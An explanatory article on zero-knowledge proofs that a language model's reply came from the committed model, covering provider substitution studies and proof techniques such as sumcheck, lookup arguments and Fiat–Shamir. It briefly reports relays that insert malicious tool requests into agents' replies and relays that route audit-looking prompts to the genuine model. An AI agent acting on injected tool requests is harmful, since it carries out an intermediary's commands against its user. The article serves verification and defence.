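# Zero-knowledge proofs that a language model's reply came from the claimed model, and how they can be gamed

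## Why users cannot tell which model answered, and what a zero-knowledge proof is

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is a cryptographic certificate that accompanies a language model's reply. Inference means running a trained model on an input. The certificate shows that a publicly described model, run on the prompt with a fixed set of secret numbers, produces that reply. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing those numbers. Cryptographers have studied zero-knowledge proofs since the 1980s but have applied them to large language models only in the last few years.

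The certificates guarantee less than a buyer may assume. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a provider can advertise one model, pass every check, and still produce replies for what a much smaller model would cost to run.

### How a reply can differ from what was sold

A language model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Most users have neither. They type a prompt into a website, or a program sends one through an application programming interface (API), and the provider's computers run the model and return text. The provider keeps the weights, which are a trade secret if the model is proprietary. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, but the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion of them, too many for most people's hardware, so its users mostly rent access too. The reply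 usually comes with a model name, which is written by the same server that sent the reply.

Large models cost more to run than small ones, so providers have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model for the one they advertise. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) list the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a quantised version, a model from another family, or a variant with further training. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. The 405-billion-weight Llama fills about 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8 bits, while the 70-billion-weight Llama needs only 140 gigabytes even at 16 bits. Not every substitution is fraudulent. As Cai and colleagues point out, a provider with overloaded machines may send some requests to a closely related model. Customers who aren't told are still no more able to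 notice. *NANOZK*, a proposal for proving inference layer by layer, adds cached replies to the list, which the provider generated earlier and sends again at almost no cost.

Many requests also pass through resellers, known as relays or routers, which offer many models through a single account, often below the official price. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider. It holds the whole exchange in plain text, so it can change the model, the instructions or the answer. An altered answer can do real damage when the customer is running an agent, a program that carries out the model's requests to use tools such as a command line. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues examined 428 routers and found 9 that inserted malicious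 tool requests.

### What measurements have found

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how often hosted models differ from the originals. In the summer of 2024, the researchers bought text from 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider's address) run by nine companies, each advertised as one of four Llama models. Because Meta had published the weights, they could run the genuine models themselves. They gave the endpoints and the genuine models the same prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles, and drew about ten completions per prompt from each. Then they tested whether texts from the two sources differed from each other more than texts from the same source do. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at full precision and at 16 bits. To give providers the benefit of the doubt, they flagged an endpoint only if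 it differed from both, and 11 of the 31 did.

Quantisation, further training, a watermark or a badly implemented sampling setting could each produce such a flag, and the test does not show which one did. Some of the differences were large, however. Perplexity's version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 differed from the reference about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter the output. One of them, Together.ai, had disclosed quantisation and passed every test, while Perplexity failed every test and had disclosed no changes.

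In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models in places where the models' owners do not sell it. They identified 17 such services through 187 research papers that had relied on them, and closely examined eight models at each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main tool was a fingerprinting program, which sends a set of chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. It matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. At two of the three services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4, an open model with 9 billion weights. The program was right 96% of the time on endpoints that the researchers had set up themselves with known models.

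A user who judged by the quality of the answers would have suspected the wrong endpoint. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions in a medical benchmark correctly through the official API and about 37% through the three shadow services, yet the fingerprints at all three still matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. One service's GPT-4o mini had a fingerprint that matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that scores within two percentage points of the real GPT-4o mini on a hard science test. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence of substitution, not as proof.

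By November 2026, the same pattern had appeared with the newest models. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that sold OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, or both. For each model, it used 25 questions that the official version could answer and cheaper models tended to miss. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price differed from the official API in accuracy on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. At the worst relay, 41% of the Opus answers were correct, while all of the official API's were. The link with price could be chance (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random. When the team retested 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 relay-model pairs had either started or stopped differing from the official API.

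Passing a test was also weak evidence that a relay used the claimed model. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that sends a quarter of its Astra requests to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, and their test caught it 4% of the time. Cai and colleagues had earlier trained classifiers to tell four models from their quantised versions, and the classifiers did about as well as random guessing. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a relay may also inspect each prompt and pass anything that looks like an audit to the genuine model.

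All these comparisons need a reference that the tester trusts, however good the statistics. Gao and colleagues had Meta's published weights, and the later studies had the official API. If a company swaps in a cheaper model behind its own official API, and nobody else holds the weights of the expensive one, the tester has no reference. Repeated sampling might reveal that the output changed between March and April, but not which month's output came from the advertised model.

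Another approach is to use cryptographic proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to a model once and then proves that this model produced each reply. Each proof has to cover the model's whole calculation.

### What the model computes

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model first converts the T tokens of the text so far into numbers by looking up each one in an embedding matrix E, which has a row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. It then adds information about each token's position, though some designs do this later, inside the attention step. The result is a table X with T rows and d columns. Each row is the *hidden state* of one token, and d is the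 *width* of the model.

The table then passes through L blocks, one after another. L is the *depth*. All blocks share the same layout, but each has its own weights. In notation close to that of Gong and colleagues, one block computes:

```
U  = LN(X)
Q  = U·W_Q        K = U·W_K        V = U·W_V
H  = softmax( Q·Kᵀ / √d_k  +  M ) · V
X′ = X  + H·W_O
X″ = X′ + φ( LN(X′)·W_1 ) · W_2
```

The first four lines are the *attention* half of the block, in which tokens exchange information. Three weight matrices turn each normalised hidden state into a query, a key and a value. The product Q·Kᵀ gives every pair of tokens a score, which is high when the query of one fits the key of the other. The mask M sets the score to minus infinity wherever the key comes from a later token than the query. The softmax function turns each row of scores into fractions that add up to 1, and H holds the averages of the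 values weighted by these fractions. In practice, the model splits the width into h slices of d_k = d/h columns, called heads. Each head does this calculation on its own slice, and the matrix W_O mixes the results.

The last line is the *feed-forward* half, which processes each token separately. W_1 turns the d numbers of a hidden state into a longer list, often of 4d numbers. The model then applies a fixed function φ, such as GELU, to each number in the list, and W_2 reduces the list back to d numbers.

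LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state before a half-block uses it. For a row x of d numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

```
LN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β
```

where γ and β are two further lists of d weights, applied entry by entry. (Real systems add a tiny constant under the division so that σ cannot be zero.)

Both halves of the block compute x + F(LN(x)). They normalise the hidden state x, apply a function F to the result, and add the output to x. Engineers call this addition a residual connection. Each block therefore adds a correction to the hidden state rather than replacing it.

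After the last block, the model normalises once more and multiplies by an output matrix D to get one score for every entry in the vocabulary. The higher an entry's score, the more likely the model is to choose it as the next token. The model appends the chosen token to the text and starts again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through all L blocks.

The architecture alone determines how many weights a model has. W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O contain d² numbers each, and W_1 and W_2 contain 4d² each if the feed-forward layer is four times as wide as the hidden state. That makes 12d² per block, so a model with d = 4,096 and 32 blocks has about 6.4 billion weights in these matrices. A company can publish the architecture, so that anyone can calculate the number of weights, and still keep their values secret.

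### Commitments and proofs

In a proof system, a *prover*, here the provider, makes a claim, and a *verifier*, who may be a user, an auditor or a regulator, checks it. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes three procedures. Key generation takes the public description of a calculation and produces two public keys, one for proving and one for checking. The proving procedure takes the public and secret data and outputs a proof, usually written π. The checking procedure takes the public data and π, but not the secret data, and outputs "accept" or "reject". Checking normally takes much less computation than proving.

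To illustrate the definitions with a toy model, suppose the prompt is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the architecture is the formula y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The provider's secret weights are w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 2, so the reply to the prompt (3, 1) is 4·3 + 2·1 = 14.

A *commitment* is a short published value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider computes it from the weights and, usually, a random number that keeps others from testing guesses at the weights. It must be hiding, so that nobody can work out the weights from it, and binding, so that the provider cannot later find different weights that match it. In the toy case, if the provider has published a commitment c to the weights 4 and 2, it cannot later pass c off as a commitment to 5 and −1, even though those weights also turn (3, 1) into 14.

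The *statement* is the public claim that the proof supports. For a language model it has four parts: the architecture A, the prompt x, the reply y and the commitment Com(W) to the weights W. In the toy case, the statement is that the prompt (3, 1) gives 14 under this formula with weights that match c. The statement needs the commitment because without it the provider could return 100 and correctly prove that some weights produce it, such as 33 and 1.

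The *witness* is the secret data that makes the statement true. For the toy model, it is the pair 4 and 2, together with the random number used to compute c. In most proof systems, the witness for a transformer also includes intermediate results such as Q, K and H for every block.

*Completeness* means that an honest prover succeeds. A provider that committed to 4 and 2, ran the formula and returned 14 can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts.

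*Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability. If 4 and 2 are the only weights that match c, then a provider that returns 15 for the prompt (3, 1) has made a false statement, and its proof will almost certainly fail. *NANOZK* puts the probability that its own system accepts a false statement below 10⁻³⁷.

For a real model, soundness in this form guarantees little. A commitment is only a few dozen bytes long, while the model has billions of weights, so an enormous number of different weight sets share any one commitment. Some of them would almost certainly produce a given false reply. Nobody can find those sets, but because they exist, the bare claim that matching weights exist is true of nearly any reply.

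*Knowledge soundness* solves this problem by requiring that anyone who can produce an accepted proof holds a witness. Here, "holds" means that an efficient procedure able to run and rewind the prover's program at will could extract the witness from it. A provider that gets the reply 15 past the verifier must therefore hold weights that match c and turn (3, 1) into 15. The weights 4 and 2 don't meet both conditions, and the binding property stops the provider from finding others that do.

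*Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. A user who has checked the proof for 14 still cannot tell whether the weights are 4 and 2, 5 and −1, or any other pair that fits. The formal definition again uses a thought experiment, in which a program that has never seen the weights, but has special powers that no real prover has, could produce proofs that look just like the genuine ones. Since the program could produce these proofs without the weights, the proofs cannot reveal the weights.

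With these terms the check on a language model's reply fits in one line, which Gong and colleagues write as

```
Verify( A, x, y, Com(W), π )  →  accept or reject
```

and an accepted π tells the verifier that the provider holds weights W that match the commitment and make the architecture A turn x into y.

### Who learns what

The proof hides the weights and the intermediate results from the user, but it does not hide the prompt from the provider, which has to read it to answer. Hiding the prompt from the provider requires a different tool, such as homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data. Peng and colleagues rate that technique as very slow and note that it does not by itself let anyone verify the result.

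Zero knowledge also doesn't hide what the replies themselves reveal. If the user of the toy model sends a second prompt, (1, 1), and receives 6, they have two equations, which are enough to recover the weights 4 and 2. The proof cannot prevent this. A transformer with billions of weights is far harder to reconstruct this way, but any protection it has against this comes from its size and from limits on access.

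In this basic form, the public statement also includes the prompt and the reply, so an outside auditor must see both to check a proof. For example, a hospital that wanted a regulator to confirm which model had answered its doctors would have to show the regulator what the doctors asked.

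## How a language model's computation is turned into a proof

A verifier who had the weights could check a reply by running the model again. A proof must let the verifier check it without the weights and with much less computation. The usual method is to turn every step of the model into equations between whole numbers, then test the equations at random points, where a false one almost never holds.

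In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) built what they believe was the first zero-knowledge proof system designed for language models, and used it to prove the computations of models with up to 13 billion weights. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues used a different method and tested it on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. In both designs, the provider converts the weights to whole numbers and commits to them, runs the model, proves that each layer was computed correctly, links the layers together and opens the commitment.

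### Converting the model and committing to it

Proof systems calculate in a finite field. In the simplest kind, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and the system keeps only the remainder of each sum or product after dividing by p. For example, −3 becomes p − 3. Language models normally use floating-point numbers instead. The computer rounds after every floating-point operation, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that the same model and prompt can therefore give different results when the hardware groups requests differently. One changed token then changes every later token.

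The provider avoids this by converting the model to fixed-point arithmetic, in which whole numbers stand for fractions at a set scale. At a scale of 256, 0.75 becomes 192 and 1.5 becomes 384. Their product is 73,728, which is at a scale of 256², so the provider divides by 256 and gets 288, which stands for 1.125. Without this rescaling, the numbers would grow with every multiplication. The division is exact in this example, but usually the provider has to round the result. In zkGPT, every weight and intermediate result is a 16-bit whole number, and each layer or table of numbers has its own scale.

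All of these numbers have to stay well below p. Modulo 101, the product of 10 and 11 is 9, so a provider could claim that the product is 9 and the equation would still hold. zkLLM and zkGPT use primes of roughly 254 bits, which leave plenty of room. Solberg's system, Sable, uses a 31-bit prime because computers handle smaller numbers much faster. But a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, not far below the prime, so Solberg has to prove for every operation that the result doesn't wrap around.

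The provider commits to the weights after this conversion, so the proof covers only the converted model. It does not show how closely that model matches the original floating-point model.

zkLLM and zkGPT use *polynomial commitments*, which let the provider commit to the weights and later prove the value of a polynomial defined by them, at a point it did not know when it committed, without revealing the weights. Opening an ordinary commitment would reveal everything in it. Both systems use a scheme called Hyrax, which is based on elliptic curves and needs no trusted party to set it up. The provider commits to the weights once and uses the same commitment for all its customers.

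It then runs the converted model on the prompt and records the intermediate results, which form the rest of the witness. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg counts about 600 billion numbers in this record. The record doesn't fit in memory, so Sable works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes what it cannot store.

### Proving a matrix product

Most of a transformer's work consists of multiplying matrices. Take a small case, over a field with a large prime p:

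```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = AB = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |              | 43  50 |
```

The provider wants to show that C is the product of A and B. It first turns each matrix into a formula. With rows and columns numbered from 0, the formula for C is

```
C̃(u, v) = 19(1−u)(1−v) + 22(1−u)v + 43u(1−v) + 50uv
```

When u and v are each 0 or 1, three of the four terms are zero, and the formula gives the entry in row u and column v. For example, C̃(1, 0) is 43. But u and v can also be any other numbers in the field. At the point (2, 3), the four terms are 38, −66, −172 and 300, which add up to 100. The formula is called the *multilinear extension* of C because no variable is squared or raised to a higher power. A larger matrix needs one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers, so 4,096 rows need 12 variables.

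Two different matrices have different extensions, and in a large field these agree at only a tiny share of points. The value at one random point therefore works as a fingerprint of the whole matrix, provided that the matrix was fixed before anyone knew the point. Suppose the verifier picks (2, 3) at random, and the provider claims that C̃(2, 3) = 100. The rule for multiplying matrices also holds for the extensions:

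```
C̃(u, v) = Ã(u, 0)·B̃(0, v) + Ã(u, 1)·B̃(1, v)
```

At (2, 3), the right-hand side is 5·8 + 6·10, which is indeed 100. A verifier with both matrices could compute this sum directly, but in a real model the sum has thousands of terms and B holds secret weights.

The *sumcheck protocol*, which dates from the early 1990s, reduces the whole sum to a single term at a random place. In the formula above, A's column number, which is also B's row number, takes the values 0 and 1. The provider replaces it with a variable X and sends the polynomial

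```
g(X) = Ã(2, X)·B̃(X, 3) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X²
```

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, as claimed. This doesn't yet show that g is the right polynomial, so the verifier picks a random value for X, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. The verifier then compares this with A and B themselves. Ã(2, 4) is 9 and B̃(4, 3) is 16. Their product is also 144, so the verifier accepts.

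Suppose the provider had changed the 50 in C to 51. The extension at (2, 3) goes up by 2·3, to 106. The true g now fails the first check, since g(0) + g(1) is still 100, so the provider has to send a different polynomial. It could send 46 + 9X + 5X², which passes the first check because 46 + 60 = 106, and which equals the true g at X = 1 and X = 2. The cheat would work if the verifier happened to pick 1 or 2. When the verifier picks 4, the false polynomial gives 162 while A and B still give 144, and the verifier rejects.

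No false polynomial could give the provider a better chance, because two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points. A false polynomial therefore passes this step with probability at most 2/p. The false entry would also have gone undetected if u or v had been 0, because it would have dropped out of the fingerprint. This adds at most another 2/p, so a wrong C is accepted with probability at most 4/p.

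Larger matrices need more rounds. If A has 4,096 columns, the sum has 4,096 terms, and numbering them takes 12 binary digits. In the first round, the provider replaces one digit with the variable X and adds up the terms over all values of the other 11. The verifier then picks a value for that digit, which halves the number of terms. After 12 rounds, the verifier has only one value of Ã and one of B̃ left to check. For a sum with n such digits and polynomials of degree d, the probability of error is at most nd/p, which here is 24/p, or less than 2⁻²⁴⁸ with a 254-bit prime.

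This also takes the provider little computation. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the work of the proof grows only with the number of entries, about 34 million in total. Field arithmetic is slower per operation, but proving the product still takes far fewer steps than calculating it. Qu and colleagues cut the work further by replacing most multiplications with additions of precomputed results, which is possible because the entries are small 16-bit numbers.

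### Why the other steps need lookup tables

The sumcheck protocol suits matrix products because they use only additions and multiplications, the operations a finite field has. But softmax needs exponentials and a division, layer normalisation needs a square root and a division, and GELU is a smooth curve that no short polynomial matches exactly. Even the matrix products need rounding afterwards. Some earlier proof systems handled these operations by breaking numbers into bits and rebuilding the calculation from additions and multiplications. According to Qu and colleagues, one of these systems needed thousands of equations to prove division and exponentiation.

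A *lookup argument* avoids most of that. With it, the provider can show that every number in a secret list appears somewhere in a public table. Suppose the table holds 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the secret list is 2, 0, 2, 1. The provider counts how often each table entry occurs in the list, which gives 1, 1, 2 and 0. Then

```
1/(X+2) + 1/X + 1/(X+2) + 1/(X+1)  =  1/X + 1/(X+1) + 2/(X+2) + 0/(X+3)
```

The left side has one fraction for each number in the list, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by its count. If the list contained a 7, which isn't in the table, the left side would include 1/(X+7), and no choice of counts could produce that fraction on the right.

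In tlookup, the version that Sun and colleagues designed for zkLLM, the provider commits to the list and the counts before the verifier picks a random value for X. The provider then supplies all the fractions and proves by sumcheck that the two sides are equal. It also proves that each fraction is correct by showing, for instance, that multiplying 1/(X+2) by X+2 gives 1. None of these calculations depends on the result of another, so a graphics processor can do them all at once.

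The equation can hold despite false entries when the list is very long. If the false entry 7 appeared exactly p times, its fractions would add up to p/(X+7), which is 0 modulo p, so they would not affect the equation. No list is that long when p has 254 bits, but Sable's p is only about 2 billion, and a single long proof contains about 700 billion lookups. Solberg therefore divides the lookups into batches of at most 2³⁰ and checks each batch against its own counts.

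The same method can prove that y = f(x) for any function f. The table now has two columns, one with every possible input and one with the matching outputs. The verifier picks a random α, and the provider proves that x + αy appears in the list made by combining each row of the table in the same way. GELU could be proved this way, but the table would need more than 4 billion rows for a 32-bit input.

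*Digit decomposition* shrinks the tables by having the provider split a long number into short pieces and look up each piece separately. One method that Peng and colleagues describe uses pieces of 5 to 12 bits. zkLLM does something similar for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. A matrix product has to be rescaled before ReLU applies, so the provider writes each entry as a multiple of the scale plus a remainder. One table covers the multiple and its ReLU, and another covers the remainder. If the multiple and the remainder can each take 2¹⁶ values, the two tables have 131,072 rows in total, while a single table would need 4.3 billion.

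### How zkLLM proves softmax

Each softmax output depends on every score in the row, so splitting numbers into digits is not enough. Qu and colleagues calculate that a table for only 32 scores of 16 bits each would need 2⁵¹² rows.

Sun and colleagues first remove the division from the softmax. Subtracting the same number from every score in a row does not change the softmax, so the provider can choose a number that makes the exponentials add up to 1. For the scores 0 and ln 3, the exponentials are 1 and 3, which add up to 4. If the provider subtracts ln 4 from both scores, the exponentials become 1/4 and 3/4, which are the softmax values.

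Proving that the provider calculated ln 4 correctly would be awkward because the calculation involves a logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Instead, the provider proves only that the final row adds up to 1, within a small tolerance for rounding. A clearly wrong shift would give the wrong total, because a larger shift makes every exponential in the row smaller and a smaller shift makes every one larger.

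That leaves the exponentials. After the shift, no score is above 0, so each one can be written as −x for some whole number x at the model's scale. The provider splits x into digits and uses the rule that the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. In decimal digits, with s for the scale,

```
exp(−347/s) = exp(−300/s) · exp(−40/s) · exp(−7/s)
```

and three tables of ten rows each do the work of one table of a thousand rows. zkLLM uses bigger digits, but the principle is the same. If one of the highest digits is anything but 0, the result is so close to 0 that the table simply gives 0. The lowest digits barely change the result, so the provider treats their factor as 1 and proves only that they are valid digits. For everything in between, the provider proves that the digits add up to x, that each factor came from its table, and that the factors multiply to the claimed result.

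The same method handles GELU. Sun and colleagues approximate GELU(z) as z times the sigmoid of 1.702z, and the sigmoid of a number is the first output of a softmax over that number and 0. Layer normalisation takes two lookups, one to scale the variance down to a manageable size and one to find the reciprocal of its square root. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which extends this kind of proof to training language models, looks up the reciprocal square root once per token instead of once per entry, because all the entries in a token's hidden state share the same variance.

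*NANOZK* shrinks the exponential table differently. It stores the exponential's value at 1,024 evenly spaced points between −8 and 0, and approximates values between them with straight lines. It treats any input below −8 as −8.

### How zkGPT avoids calculating roots and quotients

It is easier to check a division than to do one, and Qu and colleagues built zkGPT around this. The provider calculates the quotient outside the proof and supplies the answer, which cryptographers call *advice*. The proof then only has to show that the answer is right. To show that 100/7 rounds to 14, for example, the provider proves

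```
7·(2·14 − 1)  ≤  2·100  <  7·(2·14 + 1)
```

which is 189 ≤ 200 < 203. With 13 or 15 in place of 14, one of the inequalities fails. Square roots work in much the same way. The root of 50 rounds to 7 because 13² ≤ 4·50 < 15², or 169 ≤ 200 < 225.

A finite field has no natural order, so proving an inequality also requires a lookup. The provider subtracts one side from the other and shows that the difference appears in a table of the numbers from 0 up to some limit. A negative difference would be a number just below p, far beyond the end of the table. The limit can be higher than 2³², so zkGPT uses a lookup method called Lasso, which breaks one query to a huge table into several queries to small ones.

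For softmax, the provider finds the largest score in each row and computes every other score's distance from it. One table can hold the exponentials of all possible distances because the numbers have only 16 bits. The provider then divides each exponential by the row's total, supplying the quotient as advice. For GELU, zkGPT uses its own approximation, made of ReLU and a short polynomial correction.

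Every rounding requires one of these range checks, and the checks were the slowest part of the proof. Qu and colleagues reduced their number by merging neighbouring steps, which they call *constraint fusion*. In layer normalisation, earlier systems rounded the mean, then the variance, then the standard deviation. zkGPT substitutes the formulas for the first two into the third and rounds once. This is also slightly more accurate, because the single rounding gives the whole number closest to the exact result of the merged formula. In softmax, zkGPT keeps the search for the largest score separate from the exponential, because merging them would make the table depend on the whole row of scores again and bring back its 2⁵¹² rows.

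### Linking the layers and opening the commitment

In the matrix example, the verifier finished with two values to check, Ã(2, 4) = 9 and B̃(4, 3) = 16. In a real model, B is a weight matrix and A is the previous layer's output, and the verifier has neither matrix.

The 9 is a claim about the extension of the previous layer's output at a random point, just as the 100 was a claim about C. The provider runs another sumcheck on this claim, which ends in claims about that layer's input and weights. zkLLM works backwards through the model like this from the reply to the prompt, which the verifier has and can check directly. Residual connections need hardly any work, because the extension of a sum is the sum of the extensions. The verifier splits the claim in two and passes both parts back.

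The GKR protocol applies the same idea to any calculation made of layers of additions and multiplications. Each layer adds a little to the probability of error. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) cites a computer-checked bound of roughly 5w/p for a layer of 2ʷ operations. For a thousand layers of a billion operations each, the total would be about 150,000/p, which is still negligible when p is a 254-bit prime.

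zkGPT uses GKR but does not go through the model layer by layer. The provider has already committed to all the rounded intermediate results as advice, so the proof can check any step without waiting for the others. If the check of layer 7 and the check of layer 8 both refer to the same committed numbers, the two layers are linked. Qu and colleagues call this *circuit squeeze*. They place the checks for all layers side by side and combine many matrix products into one sumcheck, which keeps all the processor's cores busy.

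Some designs produce a separate proof for each part of the model. *NANOZK* proves each layer and connects the proofs through a chain of commitments, so that the output of one layer has to match the input of the next. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the provider splits a softmax into segments and proves each one. It then merges the proofs step by step until one is left. Each merged proof shows that the provider has checked the smaller proofs.

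The other value, B̃(4, 3) = 16, depends on the weights, and the provider proves it by opening the polynomial commitment at (4, 3). If the provider had run the model with a different matrix, that matrix's extension would almost certainly have a different value at this point, and the opening would fail.

This step could leak the weights if the provider took no precautions. Each opened value is an equation in the entries of B, and four independent ones would reveal the whole matrix. The polynomial g(X) also leaks information. Zero-knowledge versions of the protocol mask both with random values. zkLLM uses such a version, and Qu and colleagues say that similar masking can be added to zkGPT. Sable has no masking. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would be enough to reconstruct every weight, and recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

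### Removing the conversation

So far, the proof has been an exchange in which the verifier picks random numbers and the provider answers. Repeating this exchange for every reply would be impractical, and a third party who read the transcript later could not tell whether the two sides had agreed on the numbers beforehand.

The *Fiat–Shamir transform* replaces the verifier's choices with the output of a hash function, which turns any data into a short number that nobody can predict without calculating it. In the matrix example, the provider would hash the statement and every message so far, including the polynomial g, and use the result as X. Anyone can later repeat the hash to confirm that the provider used the right X. Sable draws about a million numbers this way for a single proof.

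The provider must choose its polynomial before it knows X. The false polynomial 46 + 9X + 5X² passes only if X is 1 or 2, but a provider that knew X in advance could always build a false polynomial that passes. The hash prevents this, because changing the polynomial also changes X.

But the provider can now make up a false proof in private, calculate the hash, and try again with a slightly different proof if the numbers are unfavourable. If one attempt succeeds with probability ε, at least one of Q attempts succeeds with probability up to about Qε. Retrying makes no practical difference with a 254-bit prime. With a 31-bit prime, however, the 2/p chance is about one in a billion, and a computer can make a billion attempts. Solberg therefore draws the random numbers from a larger field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, built on top of the small one.

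*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses the hash to choose which parts of the calculation to check. The provider runs its usual floating-point model, commits to a record of the run, and proves only the blocks that the hash selects. Each block needs to be right only within a rounding tolerance, so the provider doesn't have to convert the model to whole numbers. If half the computation in a reply is wrong, 105 random samples all miss the errors with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and even with 2⁶⁴ attempts the chance that any attempt escapes detection is only about 2⁻⁴¹. Under the default settings, however, a provider may get just under half of the computation wrong in every reply and still pass. Checking more samples lowers that limit but makes the proof take more computation.

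### Proving a reply of many tokens

Generating a reply takes one pass through the model per token, but the proof can cover a single pass instead. The attention mask keeps each token from drawing on later ones, so a token's hidden states stay the same whatever text follows. Once the reply is complete, the provider can therefore run the prompt and reply through the model together and get the scores for every position at once. For a 100-token prompt and a 500-token reply, Solberg's system proves one pass over 599 positions, leaving out the last token because it is never fed back into the model.

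The proof also has to show that each token was chosen correctly from the scores. In greedy decoding, the model picks the token with the highest score, so the provider proves that no other token scored higher. If tokens tie for the highest score, Sable picks the one that comes first in the vocabulary.

Most services draw each token at random, with probabilities set by the model's scores. If the provider could pick the random numbers, it could choose nearly any token and claim it was drawn at random. The statement being proved must therefore fix the random numbers too.

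In Sable, the user sends a random number, called a nonce, with the prompt. The provider hashes the nonce together with the commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings to get the *seed*. A hash of the seed and the token's position then gives the random number for that token. Suppose three possible tokens have weights 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10, and the random number is 0.62. Multiplying 0.62 by 10 and rounding down gives 6. The running totals of the weights are 5, 8 and 10, and 6 falls between the first and the second, so the model has to output the second token. The provider proves the weights with a table of exponentials, and uses two inequalities to prove that 6 falls between 5 and 8.

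A provider that dislikes the seed can still refuse to answer and wait for the user to try again with a new nonce. Solberg suggests that users count such refusals. Song's design also mixes in a nonce from the provider and commits the provider in advance to a secret sampling key. Song notes that a provider could try many nonces of its own until one gave a result it liked, and that the proof's guarantees don't cover this.

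The statement also needs a rule for where the reply ends. Without one, the first half of a correct reply would also count as correct, and a provider could save money by cutting answers short. Sable requires the last token to be a stop token, unless the reply has reached its maximum length, and allows no stop token before the last token.

Some systems prove only part of this computation. FlashProve, which Anthropic presented in November 2026, checks only one token per proof by default, according to Solberg: the greedy choice after a window of text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than greedy choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that was cut short as a valid shorter one.

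## What an accepted proof shows and what it leaves open

An accepted proof shows that the provider has weights that match the commitment, and that running the declared architecture with those weights on the prompt produces the reply. Gong and colleagues call this guarantee "commitment-relative". It links the reply to whatever weights the provider committed to, not to a model the verifier knows independently.

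An accepted proof doesn't show when or how the provider computed the reply. In the deployments that Gong and colleagues consider, the provider may send the reply immediately and build a proof only if someone later picks that reply for an audit. It then reruns the model or uses saved intermediate results. Song likewise notes that FlashProve-Next's proofs show that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which processor did the work.

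### Frauds that the proof prevents

A provider that committed to its model in March cannot serve a quantised version in April without customers seeing the change. The quantised weights don't match the old commitment, so the provider would have to publish a new one.

A provider cannot give selected customers a worse model as long as all customers check their replies against the same commitment. If the provider's server sent the commitment with each reply, it could send one commitment to its best customers and another to everyone else, and all the proofs would pass. The commitment therefore has to be in a public place where everyone sees the same value.

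The proof also protects against relays that tamper with prompts or replies. A relay that inserts a malicious tool request into a reply doesn't have the model's weights, so it cannot prove the altered reply. If it changes the prompt on the way to the provider, the proof is for the wrong prompt and the customer's check fails. But the customer has to get the commitment and the architecture directly from the provider. Otherwise the relay could commit to a cheap model of its own and send valid proofs for that model.

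If two customers send the same prompt, the provider can send the second customer the first one's cached reply and proof, and the check will still succeed because both are still correct. Sable and FlashProve-Next prevent this by including the customer's nonce in the statement being proved, so an old proof fails the check for a new request.

A reply without a proof has none of this protection. Suppose auditors demand proofs for 1% of replies, chosen at random after the provider has sent them. If the provider used a cheaper model for 100 replies, there would be a 37% chance that the auditors picked none of them.

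### Uses in commerce and regulation

Anthropic named several uses for such proofs when it released FlashProve. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers of routing services could check that they got the model they paid for, and that independent evaluators could confirm that they are testing the model the company serves. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) adds that AI companies could detect tampering with their own servers and that readers could check where a text came from.

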